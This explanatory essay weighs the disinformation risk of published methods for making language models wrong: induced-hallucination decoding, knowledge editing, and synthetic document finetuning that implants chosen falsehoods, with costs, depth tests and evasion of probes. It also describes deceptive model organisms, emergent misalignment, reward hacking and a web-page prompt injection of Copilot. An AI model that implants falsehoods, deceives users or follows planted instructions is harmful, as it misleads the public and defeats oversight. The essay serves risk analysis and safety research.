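# Dual-Use Risk of Published Methods for Making Language Models Confidently Wrong

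## The decision and the terms it needs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to text. Their replies sometimes contain falsehoods, written fluently and with no sign of doubt. Researchers who want to understand or fix this fault have found ways to cause it deliberately. Some methods raise a model's overall rate of factual error (induced hallucination). Others make it output one chosen false claim as fact, for example by training it on generated documents that treat the claim as true (synthetic document finetuning, or SDF). The researchers publish these methods, and their readers may include people who spread disinformation, which is false or misleading content meant to deceive.

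A researcher who has such a method must choose how much to publish. A paper can report only that a certain kind of training makes a model wrong more often, or it can describe the procedure closely enough for others to repeat it. The researcher can also release the code or the training examples, or even put the altered model online for anyone to run. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, released a set of altered models with *Did you lie?*, along with their datasets and lie detectors. They had deliberately trained the models to hide something, and one of them makes up plausible academic citations when a user asks about AI safety. The paper alone can't settle whether this helps a propagandist, because that depends on what the propagandist could already do before the paper came out.

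### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is roughly a word or part of one. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities come from the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that developers set by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller set of examples, and it takes far less computing. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, but researchers can also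 use it to make the assistant give wrong answers.

Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds its weights. Some companies keep the weights and offer the model only over the internet, where they can filter requests and watch for abuse. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Users can switch off any filter that sits outside such a model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards inside. Nobody can recall the copies or monitor them centrally. An attacker also gives up little quality by using an open-weight model, because advanced ones trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A method that requires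 access to the weights is therefore available to anyone with the skill and hardware to fine-tune.

Models also state falsehoods when nobody has tampered with them. A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement that a model makes without being told to deceive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

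Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns pre-training. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, while a stranger's birthday follows none. To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier job, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take a pile that is half valid statements and half random errors, and sort it by the model's own probabilities, calling a statement valid if its probability clears a certain cut-off. They prove that

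error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ is the gap between how often the model's own output clears the cut-off and how often the training text does. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates against one right date and "I don't know". δ is usually small too after pre-training, because the training objective pushes it down. If the date never appeared in the training text, sorting is close to a coin toss, with an error rate near one half, and the bound on writing errors climbs towards one. A related theorem puts a figure on this for arbitrary facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals turn up again and again, and models rarely miss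 them.

All this holds even if the training text contains no mistakes, and real training text contains many. But it describes the raw model, and later training removes many of the errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest survive because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy score was still slightly lower than o4-mini's.

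The proposed remedy is to announce a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns none and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, a mistake loses three points. A model that is 60 per cent likely to be right can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. Because a model can abstain, OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

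Guesses of this kind are a poor tool for deception because nobody chooses their content. When asked for the birthday three times, the model gave three different dates. Someone who wants the public to believe a particular falsehood gains little from a model whose false answer changes each time.

### Sounding sure and being sure

"Confidently wrong" can mean that a model states a falsehood without hedging (stated confidence) or that it assigns the falsehood a high probability (internal confidence). Readers can see stated confidence in the model's wording or in a score it gives itself. Internal confidence has to be measured, either from the probability of the chosen answer or by sampling several answers and checking how much they differ in meaning.

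A model's stated confidence is only loosely connected to its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 publicly available models, which answered questions and rated their own confidence from 0 to 10. On the classification tasks, the researchers compared each rating with the probability the model had given its answer. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Models tuned to follow instructions, the kind people chat with, were worse calibrated than the raw versions. Their ratings missed their real accuracy by 0.287 on average, compared with 0.191 for the raw versions. Putting praise, criticism or irrelevant text before a question raised the models' stated confidence and made it match the internal probabilities less closely.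 Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, because many different internal states produce the same rating of nine or ten.

A paper may show that a model *sounds* surer of a falsehood when its internal state has barely changed, which matters for judging the method. Readers of propaganda see only the text, so they are affected only by how sure it sounds. The internal state probably matters more to someone who wants the model to maintain the falsehood under questioning.

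High internal confidence doesn't guarantee truth either, even when the model has the right answer available. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, placed each one in a slightly different setting, and kept the cases where the answer was now wrong. Between 10 and 40 per cent of those wrong answers had confidence scores above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For a Llama model on one question set, the confident errors from two different settings overlapped by about 27 per cent, compared with under 4 per cent expected by chance, so they were not random slips. The models were small and are now old (the largest had 27 billion weights), so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. But the result shows that a model can be confidently wrong even when it has the relevant knowledge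 and no attacker has tampered with it.

### Error, implanted belief and lie

Go back to the birthday question and suppose that three models all answer "3 July".

One of them never met the date in training and is guessing. Ask again and it may say 15 June. That is an error.

A researcher can implant a false belief in a language model by fine-tuning it on documents that, for example, wrongly give a man's date of birth as 3 July. The model will then give that date every time it is asked, and if the training went deep enough, it will also agree that he was born in summer.

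The remaining model has the correct autumn date and gives it to anyone who asks plainly. It says 3 July because its operator has instructed it to mislead people. That is a lie, which Cooney and colleagues define as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Unlike the everyday definition, theirs doesn't require intent to deceive. The pressure to lie can also be indirect. In the experiments of *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), some models were told to give misleading facts, while others were only given the role of a salesperson who must close the sale by any means.

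The three answers look identical, but they differ in how long they last and who can pass them on. An instructed lie lasts as long as the instruction does. An implanted belief is stored in the model's weights, so everyone who downloads a copy gets the falsehood too.

"Belief" is shorthand here for a pattern in what a model does, and it is hard to verify. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned the sentence as a conditioned reflex, without any belief about the sky's color. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to conceal or deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

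The researchers' own models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can be compared with the answer. One model reasoned that its user was a woman, so it used feminine endings in a French translation, but it then denied having any information about the user's gender. Lie detectors that read a model's internal signals had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that came from a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, whose lies came from training (chance is 0.5). A detector that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning showed that they were lying. A paper that reports having changed what a model "believes" therefore needs to show more than a changed answer.

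That work also illustrates why anyone makes models wrong on purpose. Researchers need errors to study if they are to reduce them, and Simhi and colleagues used theirs to show that existing remedies miss many of the confident ones. To test a lie detector, or an audit for hidden behaviour, somebody must already know how the test model misbehaves. Highly capable models with hidden aims of their own are not available for study, so researchers build stand-ins with a known flaw, which they call model organisms after the flies and mice used in biology. Other researchers study data poisoning, in which somebody puts material into a model's training data to change its behaviour. To measure how much material that takes, they have to poison a model of their own.

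### Three routes to harm

A method can reach the public as disinformation in three ways. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly distinguishes prompting a model for propaganda, altering the model, and planting material that other people's chatbots repeat.

1. An operator generates propaganda. The operator uses the model as a writing tool and spreads the articles or posts it produces, perhaps as part of an influence operation, an organised and usually covert campaign to change what an audience believes or does. The audience never deals with the model. The model doesn't have to be wrong about anything, so long as it writes what the operator asks for.

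2. An operator runs or distributes a chatbot that misinforms its users. Now the model faces its audience directly and has to keep the falsehood up when people ask follow-up questions. Rohini Srihari, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told Communications of the ACM that engineering a model for deception is the most obvious way to manipulate thinking, and open models often lack the safeguards of the big commercial chatbots. The operator still has to attract users.

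3. An outsider plants falsehoods in models that others run. The outsider controls neither the weights nor the instructions, only some of what the model reads, either in training or when it searches the web to answer a question. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, put a line on his own website asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Microsoft's Copilot duly did. It was a harmless demonstration on a subject that nobody else was writing about, which presumably made it easier.

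The same release can matter on one of these routes and hardly at all on the others. The model that invents citations might be of some use on route 2, to an operator who wanted a chatbot that looks scholarly but isn't. It would add little on route 1, because a propagandist could ask an ordinary model for fake references. On route 3, an outsider has no way to put the altered model in front of somebody else's users.

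The relevant measure in each case is marginal uplift, the advantage a published method gives an attacker over the best alternative already available. If the alternative works as well and takes no more money or effort, the uplift is zero, even if the published method performs well in the laboratory.

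## Methods that make a model wrong in general

Some published methods make a model less accurate on almost everything without controlling which mistakes it makes. Researchers usually develop them for a constructive purpose, because a model that reliably gets facts wrong can help correct a good one.

### Correcting a model with a worse copy of itself

Much of this work builds on Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD). Decoding is the step in which the software picks the next token. Zhang, Cui and colleagues, at Soochow University and Tencent AI Lab, described ICD in a 2023 preprint, *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, and published a peer-reviewed version in 2025.

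They copied a model and fine-tuned the copy on false statements. To get such statements they had ChatGPT alter true ones, so that a conference in Bangkok moved to Singapore. The copy stayed fluent and kept most of its other abilities, but it made more factual errors. To answer a question, the software runs both models on the same text and marks down the tokens that the weak copy favours. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *HICD*, a later variant, write the rule like this:

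p(next token) ∝ exp[(1 + a) log p_original − a log p_induced]

Here p_original is the probability the original model gives a token, p_induced is the probability the weak copy gives it, and a sets how much the weak copy counts. ICD's formula puts the adjustable number in a different place, but the two formulas can be made to match at a = 1. In that case, a token's score is its original probability squared, divided by its probability in the weak copy. The software then rescales the scores to add up to one.

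In an invented example, a user asks when a treaty was signed. The original model gives the right year a probability of 0.5 and a wrong year 0.4, so the odds for the right year are 1.25 to 1. The weak copy gives the right year 0.2 and the wrong one 0.7. The corrected scores are 0.5² / 0.2 = 1.25 for the right year and 0.4² / 0.7 ≈ 0.23 for the wrong one, which raises the odds to about 5.5 to 1. The correction works without either model learning anything about the treaty, because the false training pushed the copy further towards a mistake that the original was already close to making.

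The division can also score a meaningless token above the correct one. Suppose the original model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a thousand, and the weak copy gives it one in ten million. Its score is 10,000, far higher than the right year's. ICD therefore considers only tokens that the original model rates as fairly likely, a rule called the plausibility constraint.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested ICD mainly on Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from Meta. One test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models tend to repeat human misconceptions. Its strictest score, MC1, is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the best true answer a higher probability than any false one. ICD raised MC1 from 37.6 to 46.3 per cent for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, and from 39.1 to 58.5 per cent for Mistral-7B, from another developer. The gain was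 much smaller in free writing, which was tested with FActScore. This method splits a generated biography into single claims and checks each against a reference. The share of correct claims rose from 63.8 to 66.3 per cent.

### The copy that is left over

An attacker would have no use for the correction but might want the weak copy, which is a complete model that works without the subtraction. Zhang, Cui and colleagues said in the preprint that their data, code and model were available, so an attacker may not have to do the training.

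The formula can also be reversed. Swapping the two models in the treaty example gives odds of about 15 to 1 for the wrong year. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tried a reversed contrast and asked for a biography of Vasily Chuikov, the Soviet general who commanded the 62nd Army at Stalingrad. The result was grammatical and almost entirely invented. In it, Chuikov graduated in 2031 from the University of Chuikov, where he had studied quantum mechanics, and took a post at the Institute of Chuikovian Mathematics.

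Nobody would believe that. The unmodified chat model had given Chuikov's birth year as 1904 instead of 1900, an error most readers would never notice. The weak copy's errors, when it is used alone, are presumably somewhere between the two in believability. Its makers chose it for how well it corrects the original, not for how well it fools readers.

Making a model inaccurate without ICD is also easy. Zhang, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on 3,500 *true* biographies, hoping to improve it, and its FActScore fell from 63.8 to 28.7. They attribute this to the model learning to answer every request, whether or not it knew the person. It gave a biography for 37.5 per cent of requests before the training and 99.5 per cent after. The raw Llama 2 model, which has had no chat training, scored 23.6, so someone who wants a model that writes unreliable biographies can download it.

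### Two successors

HICD creates the weak version without any training. A language model contains many attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on when it predicts the next one. Jiang and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly they influenced right and wrong answers on a given task, then made the top-ranked heads spread their attention evenly over all the earlier text. The model becomes worse at picking out the important parts of the passage and starts to make mistakes, which the software subtracts as before.

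This helps most when the answer depends on text in the model's input. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 78.3 to 84.3 per cent. Results on TruthfulQA were mixed, and the MC1 score fell. HICD also leaves an attacker less to keep, because there is no separate set of altered weights to share. A model that can't focus its attention on its input would probably also be bad at following a propagandist's instructions.

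Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, also trained a weak copy, but on true answers. They argue that a copy trained on a fixed set of false answers mostly repeats those types of error. Their altered training objective discourages the copy from producing the words that carry the fact. It doesn't favor any particular wrong answer, so the errors are more varied. The paper's text describes a penalty for correct words, but the printed formula only weakens the usual reward for them, so anyone repeating the work would have to determine which was meant.

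| Method | Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD | Llama 2 7B, chat | 37.6 → 46.3 | 54.6 → 69.1 | 63.8 → 66.3 |
| HICD | Llama 2 7B | 28.5 → 24.0 | 43.3 → 51.3 | no score |
| DHI | Llama 2 7B, chat | 37.6 → 41.9 | 54.6 → 72.6 | 63.8 → 68.1 |

MC2 is the share of probability that the model puts on true answers rather than false ones. Each row uses the figures from the method's own paper, which affects the comparison between DHI and ICD. Guo and colleagues report that DHI leads ICD by an average of 2.7 points across three TruthfulQA scores, but they list ICD's MC1 as 40.5, while the ICD paper reports 46.3. With the ICD paper's figures, the average lead shrinks to about one point.

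DHI is arguably less useful to a propagandist than fine-tuning a model on false answers, because fine-tuning lets the propagandist choose those answers, whereas DHI only steers the model away from the truth without controlling what it says instead. DHI also worked less well when Guo and colleagues strengthened the effect. The average score dropped from 53.2 to 50.4, which they attributed to the weak copy producing implausible or incoherent text.

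### Doubts about the benefit

If a correction doesn't really work, there is less benefit to weigh against any risk. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied models that caption images and answer questions about them. These models often mention objects that aren't in the picture. The usual correction takes the model's output and subtracts what the same model produces from a corrupted input, such as a picture with added noise or a prompt with a misleading instruction.

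Bendre and colleagues found hardly any difference between the subtraction's effect on imaginary objects, which it is meant to make less likely, and its effect on real ones, which it is meant to leave alone. In yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, whether the model was hallucinating explained under 3 per cent of the variation in the correction. In captions, the noise-based method made imaginary objects *more* likely in about two thirds of cases for one model. Random numbers of a similar size gave a lower caption error score than that method's real correction (51.4 against 57.2).

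Most of the improvement reported in earlier papers came from the plausibility constraint. The constraint rules out unlikely tokens, which pushes the model towards greedy decoding, where it always chooses the most probable token. Plain greedy decoding scored 50.0 and beat every contrastive method tested on captions.

This finding about image models doesn't carry over neatly to text. The text method ICD, from Zhang, Cui and colleagues, is a different technique from Instruction Contrastive Decoding, one of the three image methods, which has the same abbreviation. Zhang, Cui and colleagues already used greedy decoding as their baseline, so a hidden switch to greedy decoding can't explain their gains. In the image methods, the weak copy with the spoiled input could still tell almost as well as the original whether an object was there, so that information cancelled out in the subtraction. The text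 method instead subtracts a model trained to get facts wrong.

The text results suggest that the choice of weak copy matters. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues made one with only a misleading prompt, MC1 rose by a quarter of a point, compared with 8.7 points for the fine-tuned copy. Using an ordinary smaller model as the weak one lowered the score. So the critique probably applies more to HICD, which disturbs the original model without teaching it anything false, than to ICD or DHI. Running the random-number test on text models would help to settle this. If this reading is right, release decisions are harder, because the methods more likely to work are the ones that produce a copy an attacker could use.

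### Prompts and internal directions

Someone without access to a model's weights can still cause errors with a suitable prompt. In *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, Sato (2025) asked six models to help combine the periodic table and tarot cards into a scientific method of prediction. OpenAI's o3 graded the replies from 0 (fully factual) to 10 (pure invention). In the sample replies, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9, GPT-4o scored 7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2 or 3 because it pointed out that tarot has no scientific basis. Scores were significantly lower for another prompt that only asked for a comparison of the two subjects.

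The study is very small, with one main prompt and three replies per model, and o3 graded its own replies along with the others. The scores also don't separate false statements from speculation that the user had asked for. Sato's results may show which models tend to go along with a silly premise, but a propagandist gains nothing from them, because the nonsense goes to the person who types the prompt.

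Other researchers change a model's internal state while it writes. Each layer of a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect the activations from replies that show some trait and from replies that don't, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is called a direction, and adding it to the activations strengthens the trait without any training. *Persona vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a direction for hallucination.

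Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, extracted a hallucination direction from each of two small open models by comparing their right and wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. They also extracted a creativity direction by having the models write stories with and without an instruction to be unconventional. The similarity between the two directions was 0.74 in one model and 0.69 in the other, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the creativity direction made the stories more surprising and the trivia answers less accurate, seemingly because the models answered factual questions a little as if they were writing fiction. Subtracting it had the opposite effects.

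In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a similar effect in GPT-4o. Amplifying an internal feature linked to sarcasm and satire made the model produce more factual errors. Amplifying one linked to toxic characters led to more illegal advice but no more factual errors. Improving a model this way may be harder than damaging it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried to steer seven models with directions that reveal fabrication, but this did not correct them. Someone who wants errors can use a direction to make a model wrong more often, but not to choose what it is wrong about.

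### What else the training changes

Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers can make it give malicious replies to unrelated questions. Earlier researchers had found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in GPT-4o after training it to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues produced it with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each field they made separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer caused the effect, but correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

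Subtle errors did slightly more damage than absurd ones. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the training examples were wrong.

Others have since seen the effect in open models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95 per cent of the time before it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, and that a substantial share of its answers were misaligned afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether better pre-training protects a model, and it doesn't seem to. All four models in that study became misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, including one pre-trained with extra material meant to improve its behaviour.

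*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that this gives bad actors an easy way to corrupt a model broadly. For most disinformation, though, the broad corruption looks more like a nuisance to the operator. A chatbot that recommends bank robbery will not keep its users' trust for long, and it will attract attention. The damage also takes little data to undo. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to bring the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code down to 0.1 per cent. Good health advice reduced the general malice nearly as much, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the secure examples did. So the malice wouldn't necessarily stop a careful operator, who might remove it and keep some of the errors.

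It is less clear whether false trivia, the sort of material used to make ICD's weak copy, has the same effect as bad advice. Wang and colleagues did see the effect with wrong answers in maths and science, so anyone planning to release a weak copy should probably test for it first.

### What an operator would get

All of these methods produce scattered errors that the operator did not choose. This is a defect for an operator who wants propaganda written (route 1), because the articles have to make a particular claim and are more convincing if the surrounding details are right. If the model garbled names and dates, fact-checkers could easily find errors in the articles.

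A chatbot that misinforms its users (route 2) is a better fit. An operator could put a weak copy online under a respectable name, and some people would come away with false information. But the operator couldn't make it favour a candidate or blame a country for an attack. The method also doesn't give the errors belief depth, meaning that the model uses a claim in related reasoning and maintains it when challenged. A weak copy might do real harm in medicine, where almost any wrong answer can hurt somebody, though that would be closer to sabotage than persuasion.

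These methods are almost useless on route 3, because ICD, HICD, DHI and steering all require control of the model or the software that runs it, which an outsider lacks.

A weak copy might still have some value to propagandists who don't care which falsehoods people hear. They may want the public to feel that nobody can know what is true, and random errors could be good enough for that. But existing models already make random errors without any of these methods. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that 8.7 per cent of claims had support in biographies generated by Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model. Larger models start out better but get worse as they go on. With Qwen3-32B, about 14 per cent of claims were unsupported at the start of a biography, and Chakrabarti estimates that the rate more than tripled by the end.

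A weak copy of a large model would still write better than a tiny model, and this may be its only real advantage for someone who wants to spread confusion. But that person usually wants to confuse people about a particular subject. Ten conflicting accounts of who shot down an airliner might stop people from blaming anyone, but a wrong birth year for a Soviet general would not. The operator needs the model to be wrong about the airliner. Fine-tuning it only on falsehoods about the airliner might achieve that, but the operator would then be choosing what the model gets wrong rather than making it wrong in general.

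## Methods that implant a chosen falsehood

An operator who wants a chatbot to blame the wrong country for shooting down an airliner needs it to give the same wrong answer every time, with consistent details. The two main ways to produce this kind of error are to overwrite the fact in the model's weights and to train the model on many documents written as if the falsehood were true. Training on documents works much better, so a release decision is more likely to concern that method.

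### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly so that it gives a different answer about one fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues built two early editors, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), the second of which can change many facts at once. Both treat certain layers of the model as a lookup table. When the model reads "France", these layers hold a list of numbers, k, that represents the subject. Multiplying k by a matrix of weights W gives another list, v = Wk, which leads the later layers to produce "Paris" as the capital. The editor calculates a new matrix W′ so that W′k leads to "Rome" instead, while changing the results for other subjects as little as possible.

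This suits a fact that fits in one short sentence, but disinformation is usually a story. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant a whole story with AlphaEdit, a newer editor that works on the same principle. In the story, Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment in August 2022 that removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In reality, 59 per cent voted against it.

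The researchers had to cut the story into single-sentence edits. If a sentence gave too little context ("the amendment passed by 52%-48%"), the model couldn't connect it to the rest of the story. If it gave more context, the edit attached the new answer to the surrounding words as well as to the subject. Adding differently worded edits didn't reliably help. When they asked the edited model about the vote and warned it that its recent training was false, it correctly answered that the amendment had failed.

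### Training on documents from an invented world

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) starts from a detailed description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, invented one where bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake instead of 350°F. A language model lists the kinds of documents that would mention the false temperature, writes thousands of such documents and revises them to remove contradictions. The researchers then fine-tune the target model on the documents as if they were ordinary pre-training text.

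The technique was intended for safety research. One use is to replace a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with plausible but false information, so that anyone who gets past its refusals receives useless instructions. Another is to give a misaligned model a false belief that leads it to reveal its misalignment.

SDF probably generalizes further than editing because its documents are varied. For example, a recipe may state the implanted oven temperature, while an article on bakery equipment only assumes it. To predict all these texts well, the model has to connect the claim to much of what it already represents about baking. Slocum and colleagues tested this by holding the amount of text constant and varying the number of document types. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect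 reasoning.

The documents for one claim cost about $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model. Those figures exclude the computing for training, but even a small propaganda outfit could afford the text.

The documents don't have to look genuine either. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could recognise the notice when asked, but training still implanted every kind of claim except the most absurd, for which belief fell. A warning label on released documents therefore informs human readers but won't do much to protect a model trained on them.

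### How deep the claim goes

Slocum and colleagues measure how deeply a model believes an implanted claim by testing whether it uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and how closely its activations resemble those for real knowledge.

They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some described events after the model's training data ended. Others, like the Kansas story, gave a false version of an earlier event. A third group sounded plausible but contradicted specialist knowledge, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

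For comparison, the researchers also put each claim in a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot, which users don't normally see. Claude wrote 20 versions for each claim, and the researchers used the most convincing one.

**Use in related tasks.** The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The SDF and prompted models generally used the implanted claims in such tasks, but the edited models mostly did not. The false law of gravity affected estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Claims implanted by SDF also carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

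**Resistance to challenge.** The prompted models did much worse than the SDF models at maintaining the falsehood when challenged. In the Kansas example, the researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. The SDF model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent and added that a six-week abortion ban had followed. The prompted model answered that voters had rejected the amendment. The researchers then told the SDF model that a different model with false beliefs had written its earlier answer, and asked what was wrong with that answer. The SDF model raised minor objections about the ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

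In another test, Claude argued against the claim over four turns. The SDF models usually kept to the claim, and often argued back with details from the invented world. In Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on belief in six implanted claims. The model switched between the false and true versions partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

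A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most of the claims implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) as true, but they also classified claims that appeared only in a prompt as true, so this result is weak evidence of how deeply the model believes the implanted claims.

A stricter test used 20 implanted false claims, 20 implanted true ones and 20 facts that were not implanted, all in a smaller Llama model. For each of the 60, the researchers trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed every SDF claim about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. So an inspector with access to the weights might well detect a false law of physics but miss a false news story, which an influence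 operation is more likely to use.

### Which claims stay brittle

Implanting works less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model implanted with a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it recognised the error. Wang, Griffin and colleagues found the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their strictest test, the model reads a true and a false account side by side and decides which is more likely. Belief in the implanted version fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

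The original model's probabilities partly predict which false claims can be implanted. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the false answer before being trained on it, and this explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation in success on most of their tests.

Outside evidence can also weaken a claim that survives argument. When the researchers simulated a web search that returned a detailed, true account, belief in the implanted claims dropped substantially. This may only show that models defer to search results, because for most kinds of claim, a false account affected the untrained model about as strongly. An operator who gives a chatbot web access would still risk losing the implanted claim whenever the chatbot looked up the subject.

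The training can also have unwanted effects. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, a 3-billion-weight model changed related beliefs to fit the implanted claim but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-weight model kept unrelated beliefs more reliably but didn't always change the related ones. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF models tended to bring up the implanted subject in loosely related conversations. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed the claim, seemingly because the training documents kept describing it as surprising. Changes to the training reduced both tendencies but did not eliminate them.

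In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a limit of SDF that questioning the model would not reveal. Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks, known as reward hacking, can show emergent misalignment. To try to prevent this, they first used SDF to train models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models described it favourably, but still became strongly misaligned once they learned to do it. Presenting the cheating as acceptable in the prompt during that later training did prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add new associations predictably but struggles to override old ones. This limit matters a lot to safety researchers who want to control how a model develops, but less to a propagandist, whose audience will question the chatbot but won't train it further.

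Larger models don't seem to be more resistant to implanted falsehoods. Among open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones adopted the implanted claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones, and GPT-4.1 was the most affected model in its series. But all of these models are well behind the current best models, which may be better at detecting that a claim conflicts with their existing knowledge.

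### One model for any claim

SDF requires a separate training run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these runs with a single one, to make safety tests quicker to set up. They call their method prompt-conditioned SDF. They trained a model on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in a marked slot before each document. The model learned to treat whatever was in the slot as true, so they could then insert a new claim and use the model as an ordinary chatbot.

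The belief rate is the share of replies that act on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about claims that were not in the training set, Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09 before training. The rate rose to 0.65 with 100 training claims and 0.86 with 10,000. On questions that required indirect reasoning, the new model came close to per-fact SDF, except for claims about events after its training data ended.

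It abandoned the claim more often than the per-fact models did when users pushed back. In one test, a user asked whether the claim was accurate, objected that reliable sources contradicted it, and finally told the model to correct itself. The untrained model, with the claim in its prompt, maintained the claim through both objections in 0.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the trained model. The figure rose to 55 per cent after Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without naming its source.

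The model's internal activations support the same conclusion. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates these activations into words as the model processes text. They counted how many of the ten leading words it produced just after the claim meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.534 such words for a false claim and 0.007 for a true one. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so it barely distinguished the two.

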